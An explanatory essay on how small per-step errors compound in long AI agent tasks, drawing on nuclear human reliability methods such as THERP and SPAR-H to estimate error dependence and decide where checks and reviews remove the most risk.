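# Compounding errors in long AI agent tasks and where to place checks

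## Long agent tasks and the arithmetic of small errors

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running programs, filling in forms or sending messages. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. A task can take anywhere from a handful of actions to thousands, and a long task can fail often even if each step rarely fails. To deal with the same problem in control rooms, nuclear engineers developed human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often operators fail at defined tasks.

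A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened and schedules any checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus its harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate, because the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. The wider definition is more convenient for discussing reliability, since a fault in either the model or the harness can make the task fail.

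Suppose an online shop prints the wrong total on invoices whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code for "discount", opens the file that computes prices and the file that lays out invoices, and runs the existing tests. It changes the calculation and the layout, adds a test for discounts, and runs all the tests again. A monthly report now rounds differently, so the agent fixes that too, then writes the developer a summary. Each of these actions, with the decision behind it, is a step. The whole attempt is a run, and the full record of the run is its trajectory.

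In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) split every step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment sends back. They collected 2,518 trajectories. Runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, averaged 28 steps, and the longest runs in the collection reached 200.

Any step can go wrong. Suppose the shop's code still contains an abandoned version of the price file, and the agent edits that one. The edit is clean and the old tests pass, but every later step relies on a fix made in the wrong file.

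### The multiplication rule

Suppose a run needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and a single error ruins the run. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is p × p. A third step multiplies this by p again, and so on, which gives

P(run succeeds) = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
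| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right finishes a 100-step job a little more than a third of the time. Its chance of getting every step right drops below one half at step 69. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand raises its chance of finishing the 100-step job to about 90%. For a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, the per-step success rate has to be the thousandth root of 0.9, or about 0.9999, which allows one error in roughly 9,500 steps.

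The same figures recur along the diagonals of the table because, when the per-step error rate ε = 1 − p is small, pⁿ is very close to e^(−εn). The success rate then depends only on εn, which is the expected number of errors in the run. A run with one expected error has a 37% chance of success, and a run with a tenth of an expected error has a 90% chance, regardless of length. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of run that an agent completes at a given success rate.

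### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what this calculation takes for granted. Miranda's subject is generated text, but the list carries over to agent steps, and real runs can break every item on it:

- Every step has the same error rate. In the invoice job, listing a folder almost never goes wrong, while choosing which of two price files to edit easily can.
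- Errors are independent. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the agent went wrong in 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and in 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one.
- Nothing repairs an error. In practice a failing test often exposes a bad edit, and the agent changes it.

These departures from pⁿ do not all change the success rate in the same direction. If the average error rate stays fixed, varying it between steps slightly lowers the chance of finishing the job without an error. The kind of steps a longer job adds matters more. The success rate falls much more slowly than pⁿ if the extra steps are mostly folder listings, but may fall faster if they are mostly decisions.

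Dependence has a larger effect, and a less obvious one. Imagine a hundred runs of 100 steps in which 1% of all steps are wrong. Scatter the errors at random and about 37 runs stay clean. Put all of them into a single run and 99 stay clean. The figures from Rahman and colleagues lie between these extremes. If their two rates held throughout, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run, and the rule would leave only 25% of 28-step runs free of error. Yet an error-free run only ever faces the lower rate, 3.0%, and its chance of lasting 28 steps is 43%. Anyone who feeds an average error rate into the formula will be too gloomy about clean runs whenever errors cluster like this. (Hard tasks may account for part of the clustering, since every step of a hard task is likelier to go wrong.)

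Clustering can also do harm, but only when errors are repairable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which errors left in the input raise the error rate of every later step. The rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the rate would reach about 7% by step 100. The paper offers this model as an intuition and fits neither value to data. A rising error rate does no further harm to a run that one error has already ruined, but it makes recovery harder in a run that can still be repaired, because repairs have to keep pace with more frequent new errors.

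### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the formula is Yann LeCun's argument about language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, argued that errors must therefore accumulate. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows, and he added on his slide that only a major redesign could fix this. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that he repeated at a seminar in September 2025 that such models "are doomed". He acknowledged the argument's weak point in the interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, where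 he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

The usual reply is that models can notice a mistake and correct it. In the discussion beneath the essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed to models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, so the probability of error rises and then falls. Another participant still had a narrower worry, that a model trained only to imitate human text drifts, as it writes, into situations which that text never covered. This argument is better than the formula, but it depends on how the model is trained, so it becomes weaker as developers train agents on their own attempts. Chen and colleagues cover this practice in a full section of their survey.

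In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depended noticeably on distant context, and they argue that these key tokens carry nearly all the risk of error. If a long text contains only a few more key tokens than a short one, reliability need not fall sharply with length. That is plausible, but they concede that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

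LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, but the paper's mathematics is less pessimistic than the slide. One of its propositions assumes that each step has an error rate ε and that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again with probability at most c. The share of correct runs settles where the runs going wrong at each step balance those recovering, at no more than c/(c + ε). If ε is 1%, this upper limit is zero with no recovery, 50% when c is 1%, and 90% when c is 9%, even for runs of unlimited length. The paper considers accidental recovery, for which c is tiny, but a good test suite can make c large.

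Some errors can't be undone, though. Wang and colleagues work through an illustrative model with a third state, irreversible failure. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If runs with an error also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that figure rises to about 60%. The decline still eventually becomes exponential, as in LeCun's curve, but recovery reduces the long-run loss from 3% to about 0.5% per step.

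The argument has predicted the performance of language models poorly. Miranda calculates that an error rate of 1% per token would spoil half of all answers within about 70 tokens, which is a few sentences. Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models turned a profit in most runs. According to the formula, a model would have an even chance of getting through that many tokens only if it made fewer than four fatal errors per hundred million tokens. Models make errors far more often than that, so most of their errors are evidently not fatal.

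### A baseline to compare against

Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a useful null model, a simple prediction to test against data, but say nobody has confirmed it as a law. It implies a constant hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, and the studies they review do not show one. Coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, and failures cluster at particular stages of a run. In Vending-Bench, every model had some runs that went fine and others that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered, so an average success rate describes neither kind of run well. The meltdowns had no clear link to the model's context window filling up.

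In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the rule directly. They built simulated web services and gave 19 models jobs there, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each subtask appeared both on its own and in a chain of up to 20. The rule predicts a chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its separate subtasks. The prediction matched the result for chains of two, at about 84%, but for chains of 20 the rule predicted 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%.

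We cannot attribute the whole 33-point gap to dependence or recovery, because the chain grader forgave slips that would have failed a separate subtask. It checked only the final result and the earlier results that later ones relied on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early part of a given service tends to handle the rest, which is a helpful form of dependence. They do not separate the two effects. The test does show that multiplying success rates from short tasks is not a sound way to estimate the reliability of a long one.

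### What counts as a step

All of this assumes that n is known, and it often isn't. Wang and colleagues list several measures of a run's length, including turns of the agent's main loop, tool calls, tokens, elapsed time and changes to outside systems. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where some code was. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes, most of them spent waiting for a reply. The damage came from the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent, renaming a user account and sending the question to the wrong person. Depending on the measure, n for this run could be 98 or 2.

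Any unit works as long as the error rate is measured in the same one. If each tool call succeeds with probability 0.99, a run of 100 calls succeeds 37% of the time. Counting the same run as 25 loop turns of four calls gives the same result, because each turn succeeds with probability of about 0.96. The estimate can be wrong when a rate per tool call is applied to a count of something else, such as subtasks. In *APIFlow-Bench*, successful runs on chains of 20 subtasks used a median of 14 tool calls (leaving out the chains that no model could pass), because an efficient agent could skip some of the listed work.

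Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can also lengthen a run, turning a task of twenty operations into eighty, so they distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run actually reaches. A long run may therefore reflect a hard task or an easy one done badly. If each step has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds is 82% over twenty steps and 45% over eighty. Neither figure is right for a run with retries, because the first leaves the retries out and the second treats each one as another chance to fail, when some of them are the reason the run survives.

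So a forecast for the invoice job should account not only for p and n but also for whether one mistake makes the next more likely and how often something in the run corrects a mistake. A developer with time for only one check also needs to know whether it would remove the most risk just after the agent picks a file to edit, once the tests have passed, or right before the new invoices go out to customers.

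## Estimating operator error in a nuclear plant: the THERP method

Nuclear safety analysts have long had a procedure for finding where a check removes the most risk. They split a job into small actions, give each action an error probability, work out which errors would cause a failure without being caught later, and add up the probabilities of those errors. The best-known version is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

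Alan Swain of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, presented THERP at a symposium in 1962, as Boring (2012) recounts in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*. A monograph followed, Swain's *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963). Through the 1960s Swain and his colleagues collected data on human error, mainly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable. He then applied the method to power plants in WASH-1400, a 1975 US study of reactor risk. Swain and H. E. Guttmann gave the method its final form in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. (A 1980 draft by Swain and Guttmann is also online, but it numbers its tables differently.)

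The handbook describes the method and provides tables of human error probabilities (HEPs). An HEP is the number of errors made on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error.

### A small leak, step by step

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion to the handbook, works through one hypothetical job from start to finish. A reactor has been losing cooling water through a small leak for about an hour, and the operators have diagnosed the leak and completed their immediate responses. They now have to keep the coolant's pressure and temperature within permitted limits, start cooling the plant down, and watch the tank that supplies emergency water. When the water in the tank falls to the six-foot mark, they have to open two valves so the pumps can draw water from the reactor building's sump instead.

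The analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk through the procedure at the control panels, until the analyst understands it almost well enough to carry it out. The analyst then breaks each step into single actions and lists the likely errors at each one. These depend a good deal on the layout of the controls. Coloured tape marks off one group of four valve switches, so an operator is unlikely to pick the wrong group, but could easily confuse the fourth switch with a similar one right beside it. Bell and Swain list 27 possible errors for the control room.

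These are either errors of omission, such as forgetting a step, or errors of commission, such as misreading a dial or turning a switch the wrong way. Each one gets an HEP from the handbook's tables. An operator who follows a long written procedure without ticking off the steps has a 0.01 probability of skipping any given step. The probability of misreading a number is 0.001 on a digital display, 0.003 on a dial, 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.01 on a graph.

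These values describe experienced staff in normal conditions, so the analyst next adjusts them for performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make errors more or less likely. In this emergency the operators are under moderately high stress, which doubles the HEP for single actions and multiplies it by five for tasks that need continuous monitoring. A second operator in the control room lowers the HEPs, but Bell and Swain assume that this colleague is busy directing someone else by telephone, mostly trusts the operator at the panel, and therefore catches only about half of the errors.

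The engineers who analyse the plant's systems decide that 16 of the 27 errors would not contribute to the failure under study. They set two more aside for separate analysis, which leaves nine.

| Error | From the tables | Under stress | With a second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget to monitor pressure and temperature | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Misread pressure on the chart recorder | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.0155 |
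| Misread temperature on the digital display | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Misread the graph of permitted values | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0263 |
| Forget to start the cooldown | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Forget to respond to the tank level | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Misread the tank level on the dial | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.0076 |
| Choose the wrong valve switches | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Turn the valve switches the wrong way | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

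An event tree puts the nine errors in order. Each action is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right, and a failure ends the path. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The crew forgets to monitor with probability 0.0102. It remembers to monitor but misreads the pressure with probability 0.9898 × 0.0155, or about 0.0153. The probabilities of all nine failure paths add up to 0.0815, so the crew fails about one time in twelve.

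Multiplying the nine success probabilities gives the same answer, so up to this point THERP is the multiplication rule with a separate error rate for each step. Separate rates are more useful than an average rate because they show that misreading the chart recorder and misreading the graph make up about half of the risk.

### Alarms, later steps and second people

A recovery factor is anything that lets someone notice and correct an error before it does harm. Analysts often leave recovery factors out of the first calculation, because including them can only lower the estimate. They then add them for the sequences that still look dangerous.

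In the leak example, an alarm sounds when the level in the tank reaches the six-foot mark, which reminds an operator who has forgotten the tank. Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are going off by then, and the handbook gives a 5% chance of failing to respond to any given one. The alarm cuts the probability of forgetting the tank from 0.0102 to about 0.0005. But the crew's overall chance of failure falls only from 8.2% to 7.3%, because forgetting the tank was a small part of the total.

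Changing the instruments reduces the chance of failure much more. Bell and Swain replace the chart recorder with a digital meter and redraw the graph to make it easier to read. Together with the alarm, these two changes lower the chance of failure to 4.2%. Even a moderate improvement at the step where most of the errors happen helps more than an excellent check on a minor error.

A later step can also reveal an error. In another of Bell and Swain's exercises, a plant has lost power and an operator has to work several valves by hand while talking to the control room by telephone. If the operator turns the wrong valve, feedback from the control room exposes the mistake and the operator can correct it immediately. The analysis therefore treats every wrong choice of valve as recovered, and the event tree gives a success probability of almost exactly 1. But that probability doesn't account for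 a late start. The work has to start within five minutes, and Bell and Swain estimate that a novice who is outside the control room when the power fails would need at least nine and a half minutes to start it.

Some errors leave no clue. After a reactor has shut down because three sensor amplifiers were set wrongly, a technician adjusts all three against a reference voltage. If the technician sets the reference wrongly, all three amplifiers will be wrong. Each will need a large adjustment, but the technician expects that after the shutdown, so nothing looks odd. A coding agent can make the same kind of error if it misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the test from that misunderstanding.

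The third kind of recovery is a check by a second person. Once a month an operator tests an emergency diesel generator and then has to return it to automatic start. Bell and Swain put the chance that the operator leaves it in manual at 0.009. They then add a check in which the supervisor sends a second operator to look at the switch. The check fails if the supervisor forgets to give the order (probability 0.01), the second operator forgets to go (0.001), or the second operator goes but doesn't notice a wrong setting (0.05). One of these happens about 6% of the time. With the check, the chance that the generator stays in manual drops by a factor of about 17, to 0.009 × 0.06 = 0.00054.

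Most of that 6% comes from looking straight at a switch in the wrong position and not noticing. Bell and Swain's explanation is that checkers expect the position to be right, so they tend to see it that way. The expectation is reasonable, since the switch is right 99 times in 100, but a more reliable operator may make for a less attentive checker. Bell and Swain add that a reduction by a factor of 17 is unusually large and depends on a direct order to check one particular thing. The colleague in the control room, who has other work to do, misses half of the errors instead of a twentieth.

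People often sign off on work without checking it. In an exercise on testing a pump, the supervisor reads the recorded flow rate and confirms that the operator has signed the form. Bell and Swain give no credit for this, because the supervisor doesn't check whether the operator has put the valves back. A developer who approves an agent's work after reading only its summary is in much the same position.

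The timing of a check limits how much it can help. Suppose the plant inspects the switch halfway through the month instead of right after the generator test, again with a 5% chance of missing a fault. A wrong setting now lasts 378 hours on average instead of 720, so the chance that the generator is unavailable at a random moment falls from 0.009 to about 0.005. Even a perfect inspector could only halve that chance, because the fault would have lasted half the month by then.

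### The multiplication rule with corrections

These examples suggest a simple correction to the rule pⁿ. Suppose an agent makes an error at a step with probability e, and a check finds and repairs the error with probability r. An error survives only if it happens and the check fails, which has a probability of e(1 − r). The step therefore ends well with probability 1 − e(1 − r). If this holds independently for each of n steps, and one surviving error ruins the run, then

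P(run succeeds) ≈ (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step and a recovery probability of 90%, the rate of surviving errors is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step. An agent with a 0.1% error rate and no checks would leave as many errors.

Halving the share of errors that a check misses reduces uncaught errors as much as halving the error rate. The next table shows the effect of several checks on an agent that makes errors at 1% of steps. The miss rates for the control-room colleague and the diesel checker are used only for illustration.

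| Check after every step | Errors missed | Surviving errors per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 37% |
| Busy colleague | 50% | 0.5% | 61% |
| Check with 90% recovery | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Second person sent to look | 6% | 0.06% | 94% |

The recovery probability r is usually the product of several other probabilities. For the diesel generator, someone has to order the check, carry it out and recognise the fault. These steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.95, so r is about 0.94. For an agent's check, the product must also include the probability of a correct repair. If tests run after 80% of edits, expose 95% of the bad ones and lead to a correct repair 90% of the time, they recover only 68% of errors.

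The formula leaves out the errors that checks can cause. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and the agent breaks something in one in ten of its attempts to fix them. This would add new errors in about 0.2% of steps, twice as many as survive a check with 90% recovery. The success rate over 100 steps would then be about 74% instead of 90%.

The formula also assumes that an agent's errors are no harder to catch than any others. But a model that reviews its own work may miss an error because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. THERP accounts for this dependence by grading it in five levels, from none to complete.

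### SPAR-H, the simplified successor

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work, and some simpler methods are based on it. One of them, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), replaces the long tables with two starting values, an HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that action covers simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial, while diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, from interpreting a confusing situation to merely deciding to act.

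Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both thinking and acting unless they have a good reason not to, because people rarely act without some thought. At the starting values, an operator is ten times more likely to make an error in thinking than in acting. The same is probably true of agents. For example, when an agent edits an abandoned file, the editing tool works correctly, but the agent has chosen the wrong file.

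The analyst then adjusts the two values for eight performance shaping factors:

- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- ergonomics, including the design of displays and controls
- fitness for duty
- work processes

An analyst who lacks the information to judge a factor leaves it at its normal value. Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. A complicated task takes longer, so an analyst might raise the estimated chance of error once for complexity and again for lack of time. Both adjustments are justified only if each factor separately makes errors more likely.

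### How far to trust the numbers

The most common complaint about HRA is that it rests on too little data. Most of the handbook's HEPs are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and Bell and Swain acknowledge that the ranges around them come from judgement. For the HEP of 0.01 for skipping a step, the range is about 0.003 to 0.03. Uncertainty of this size adds up quickly over a whole job. For adjusting the three amplifiers, Bell and Swain calculate a 0.1% chance of failure in the best case, with an experienced technician, and 5% in the worst case, with a novice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since tried to improve the evidence, and its staff have compiled data on human error from an extensive literature review for a newer method, IDHEAS-G.

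Analysts also disagree with one another. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) responds to two frequent criticisms, that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods make different assumptions, which can lead to different results. In the diesel generator example, Bell and Swain assume that operators who follow the written procedure fail to use its tick boxes properly half the time, and they invite analysts who know the plant to change that figure. With every other estimate unchanged, an analyst who believed that operators always used the boxes properly would put the chance of leaving the generator in manual at 0.5%, while one who believed they never did would put it at 1.2%, more than twice as high.

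The criticism of THERP that matters most for agents is that it handles wrong decisions poorly. The leak example begins after the operators have correctly worked out what is happening. Most of the HEPs in the handbook are for people following rules, and Bell and Swain concede that there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. The handbook's model of diagnosis bases the probability that the crew has failed to diagnose the problem on the time since the first clear sign of trouble, but it can't explain why a crew settles on the wrong diagnosis. Analysts also seldom consider actions outside the procedure. They may predict that an operator will reach for the wrong switch, but they don't usually work out which switch or what it will do.

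Later methods try to fill this gap. CREAM, published in 1998, puts more weight on cognition. ATHEANA, from 2000, focuses on the context in which people make errors and gives explicit guidance on finding errors of commission. Boring replies that the handbook discusses all of these subjects, and that analysts still use THERP widely and successfully but rarely use some of the newer methods. That is a good argument that THERP is practical, but it doesn't show that its probabilities are right.

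The HEPs are easier to defend as a basis for comparison than as exact values. In their 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann wrote that the HEPs should be good enough to compare different arrangements of equipment, procedures and operating practices within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. If every HEP in the leak example were twice too high, the 8.2% would be badly wrong, but better displays would still be a better investment than the alarm. The ranking is less secure if the HEPs are wrong by different amounts. If operators actually read graphs very well and forget tanks often, the alarm could be the better investment. Bell and Swain recommend changing the doubtful values one at a time to see whether the conclusion holds.

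### From operators to agents

Much of the method carries over easily to AI agents. A developer can split a task into steps, list what could go wrong at each one, and ask which errors would spoil the result. An event tree works as well for a program's actions as for a person's. Recovery factors also have counterparts, since an error message acts as an alarm, a failing test is a later step that reveals a mistake, and a reviewer is a second person.

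THERP's tables of human error rates don't apply to AI agents, because we can't infer how often a language model picks the wrong file from how often people misread chart recorders. Stress multipliers, fatigue and fitness for duty have no direct counterpart in a language model either. A prompt full of urgent language may lead a model to write worse code, but that would be an effect of the text and would need to be measured as one.

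Replacing the tables with measured error rates should be easier for agents than it was for people. Nuclear emergencies are rare, and an operator can't go through the same one a thousand times without remembering the earlier attempts. With an agent, a developer can save the state of a run just before a step and replay the step from there. If 10 of 1,000 replays go wrong, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That is narrower than the range the handbook gives for most of its HEPs. But the estimate applies only to that model, harness and kind of step, so developers have to measure again when the model changes.

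The same replays can measure performance shaping factors. The developer changes one condition, keeps everything else fixed, and divides the new error rate by the old one. Several conditions are worth testing:

| Factor for operators | Candidate for agents | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|
| Displays and controls | Tool quality | Clear error messages against vague or missing ones |
| Written procedures | Ambiguous instructions | The original request against one that names the file to change |
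| Complexity | Context length | A full history of the run against a short, accurate summary |
| Experience and training | Familiarity of the task | A common programming library against an in-house one |

Some of these candidates may turn out not to matter. For example, the meltdowns in Vending-Bench had no clear link to a full context window, although one might expect a model to make more errors as its input fills up. The warning about counting an influence twice also applies here. Long histories tend to come from hard tasks, so anyone who simply compared long runs with short ones would attribute errors caused by task difficulty to context length.

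Boring describes a newer branch of HRA in which simulated operators go through simulated accidents and make decisions as the situation changes. This requires a realistic model of a human. A developer testing an AI agent this way needs only a realistic copy of the environment, because the agent itself can take part.

The list of steps is the hardest part of the method to transfer to agents. Bell and Swain start from a written procedure, and their operators mostly either follow it or make mistakes while following it. An agent usually receives a goal and chooses its own steps, so two runs of the same task can have quite different event trees. The developer has to build the tree from recorded trajectories, so it will contain only the errors that occurred in them. If an agent assigned to fix an invoice also cleans up the customer database, and no recorded run has done this before, the tree will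 have no branch for it.

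## Measuring dependence between errors in a reactor simulator

In the leak example, the second operator in the control room misses about half of the first operator's errors. That share comes from an equation in THERP, not from observation. THERP has five such equations for dependence, the extent to which failure at one task or check changes the chance of failure at another. Each equation takes k, the probability that the second task fails if the first has no influence on it, and gives the probability that the second task fails given that the first has failed.

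| Level of dependence | Equation | Degree of dependence | Result if k = 0.01 | Result if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 14.3% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50% | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the five equations to one. If a is the degree of dependence, written as a fraction, then

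P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

This is a weighted average of certain failure and k. With a = 1/20, it becomes 1/20 + 19k/20, the equation for low dependence. When k is small, the result depends far more on a than on k. Under high dependence, the second task fails about half the time whether k is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. They pick a higher level if the two tasks are close in time and place, if their functions are related, or if the people doing them are alike. For example, someone checking a tax return who adds up a column of figures again in the same order will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up makes dependence low, though a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day, the arithmetic counts as independent. But if an instruction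 on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably read it the same way the next day, so dependence is still high or complete.

The three middle values are also judgements. An earlier scheme set low dependence at 25%, but THERP's designers dropped it because the jump from independence was too large. For two tasks with k = 0.01, a 25% value would make a double failure about 26 times as likely as under independence, while 5% makes it about six times as likely. The handbook recommended revising the values once data became available, but Yang and Park point out that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

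### Student operators at a simulated reactor

Yang and Park estimated a from records of the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program at Idaho National Laboratory, in which 36 students and 36 professional operators worked on simplified reactor simulators. The professionals rarely made errors, so Yang and Park used only the students' records. The students followed a startup procedure on the Compact Nuclear Simulator to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50%. Yang and Park selected 11 actions from the procedure that at least one student had failed or that could have spoiled the startup.

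For a pair of actions, let w be the number of students who failed the first and m the number who failed both. The ratio m/w estimates the probability of a second failure after a first. Setting it equal to the formula above and solving for a, as a percentage, gives

a = 100(m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

If two students failed the first action, one of them also failed the second, and k is 0.001, then a is 49.95%. Yang and Park set negative values of a to zero. They couldn't get k from the experiment because earlier errors may have affected every action in it, so they used 0.001, SPAR-H's starting value for simple actions.

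| Steps of the procedure | Students | Failed the first step | Failed both | Estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 25% | 2 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 25% | 1 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 6% | 1 | 100% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 13% | 1 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 13% | 2 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 33% | 1 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 33% | 1 | 25% |

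Every estimate is above THERP's moderate level of 14.3%, but the experiment was too small to show that the lower levels are too optimistic. At most five students failed any first step in the table, so the smallest possible estimate above zero was 20%, from one joint failure among five.

Six of the eight estimates depend on a single student who failed both steps. If two students fail the first step and one of them also fails the second, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Two of the figures don't fit whole numbers of students. The 53% for steps 4.1 and 8.4 implies that 3.75 students out of 15 failed step 4.1. Presumably 4 out of 16 failed it, and one of the 16 has no result for step 8.4. The estimate should then be about 50% or 67%, depending on whether that student was one of the four.

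The borrowed value of k is a bigger problem. Students failed the first steps in the table between 6% and 33% of the time, so 0.001 is far too low for them. A third of the students failed step 8.4 overall, so it is no great surprise that about half of those who had failed step 4.1 failed it too. With k at one third, the estimate for this pair falls from 53% to 30%. (That probably overcorrects, because the overall failure rate includes any effect of dependence.)

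Steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 give the most convincing evidence of dependence. The table implies that the same two students failed both steps and the other 13 passed both. If the errors were unrelated, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 105, but among dozens of pairs, a match could still occur by chance. The two steps are on the same page of the procedure, use the same part of the display and involve the same kind of work.

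Yang and Park also ran a regression to see which similarities between two actions go with higher dependence. If the actions were alike in all six respects they coded, the predicted degree of dependence was 94%. Each difference changed the prediction:

| What differs between the two actions | Change in a, in percentage points | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | −40 | Yes |
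| Area of the display | −26 | Yes |
| Type of error | −22 | Yes |
| Page of the procedure | −6 | No |
| Type of component | +9 | No |
| Cognitive activity, such as planning or execution | +28 | Yes |

The last result is unexpected. Yang and Park suggest that operators often diagnose a problem and then act on it, so two different activities may be parts of one continuous task. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The six factors account for only 37% of the variation in the estimates. Steps 8.4 and 8.7.1 differ only in the area of the display, so the regression predicts 68% for them, but the estimate is 20%.

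The p-values imply that the regression used more than forty pairs, not the eight in the table. But the pairs all come from 11 actions by the same small group of students, so they overlap heavily, and an ordinary regression treats them as independent. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data. So far, their estimator is more useful than their results, especially for AI agents, because an agent's steps are easy to replay.

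### One error causing another, or one cause behind both

The two students who failed steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 may have failed the second because of a mistake at the first. Or they may have been tired or badly prepared, and likely to fail both anyway. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, calls the first case direct dependence and the second indirect dependence, in which both tasks share a performance shaping factor such as stress.

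A shared condition can by itself make errors quite dependent. Suppose one request in ten is ambiguous, and an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of two steps when the request is clear and a 20% chance at each when it is ambiguous. The average error rate per step is 2.9%, but when a run has an error at the first step, it also has one at the second 14% of the time. This corresponds to a degree of dependence of about 12%, although neither error affects the other.

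The two kinds of dependence need different remedies. If an agent has edited an abandoned file and later steps build on that edit, returning to a checkpoint and choosing the right file prevents the later errors. If the request was ambiguous, it is still ambiguous after the agent returns to a checkpoint, and the agent may well go wrong again. To tell the two apart, a developer can replay a run from the same saved state, giving half of the replays a correct first step and the other half a planted error. The request is the same in both halves, so any difference in later errors comes from direct dependence. The replays with a correct first step also provide a value of k for that situation, whereas Yang and Park had to borrow one.

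Boring proposes simulating operators with indirect dependence alone. In his framework, performance shaping factors take time to build up and fade, so an operator may still be stressed after the emergency ends. One factor can also worsen another, as when a complex task adds to workload and stress. Boring offers no data for this. Without direct dependence, the framework would suit agents poorly, because a wrong edit stays in the files until something removes it.

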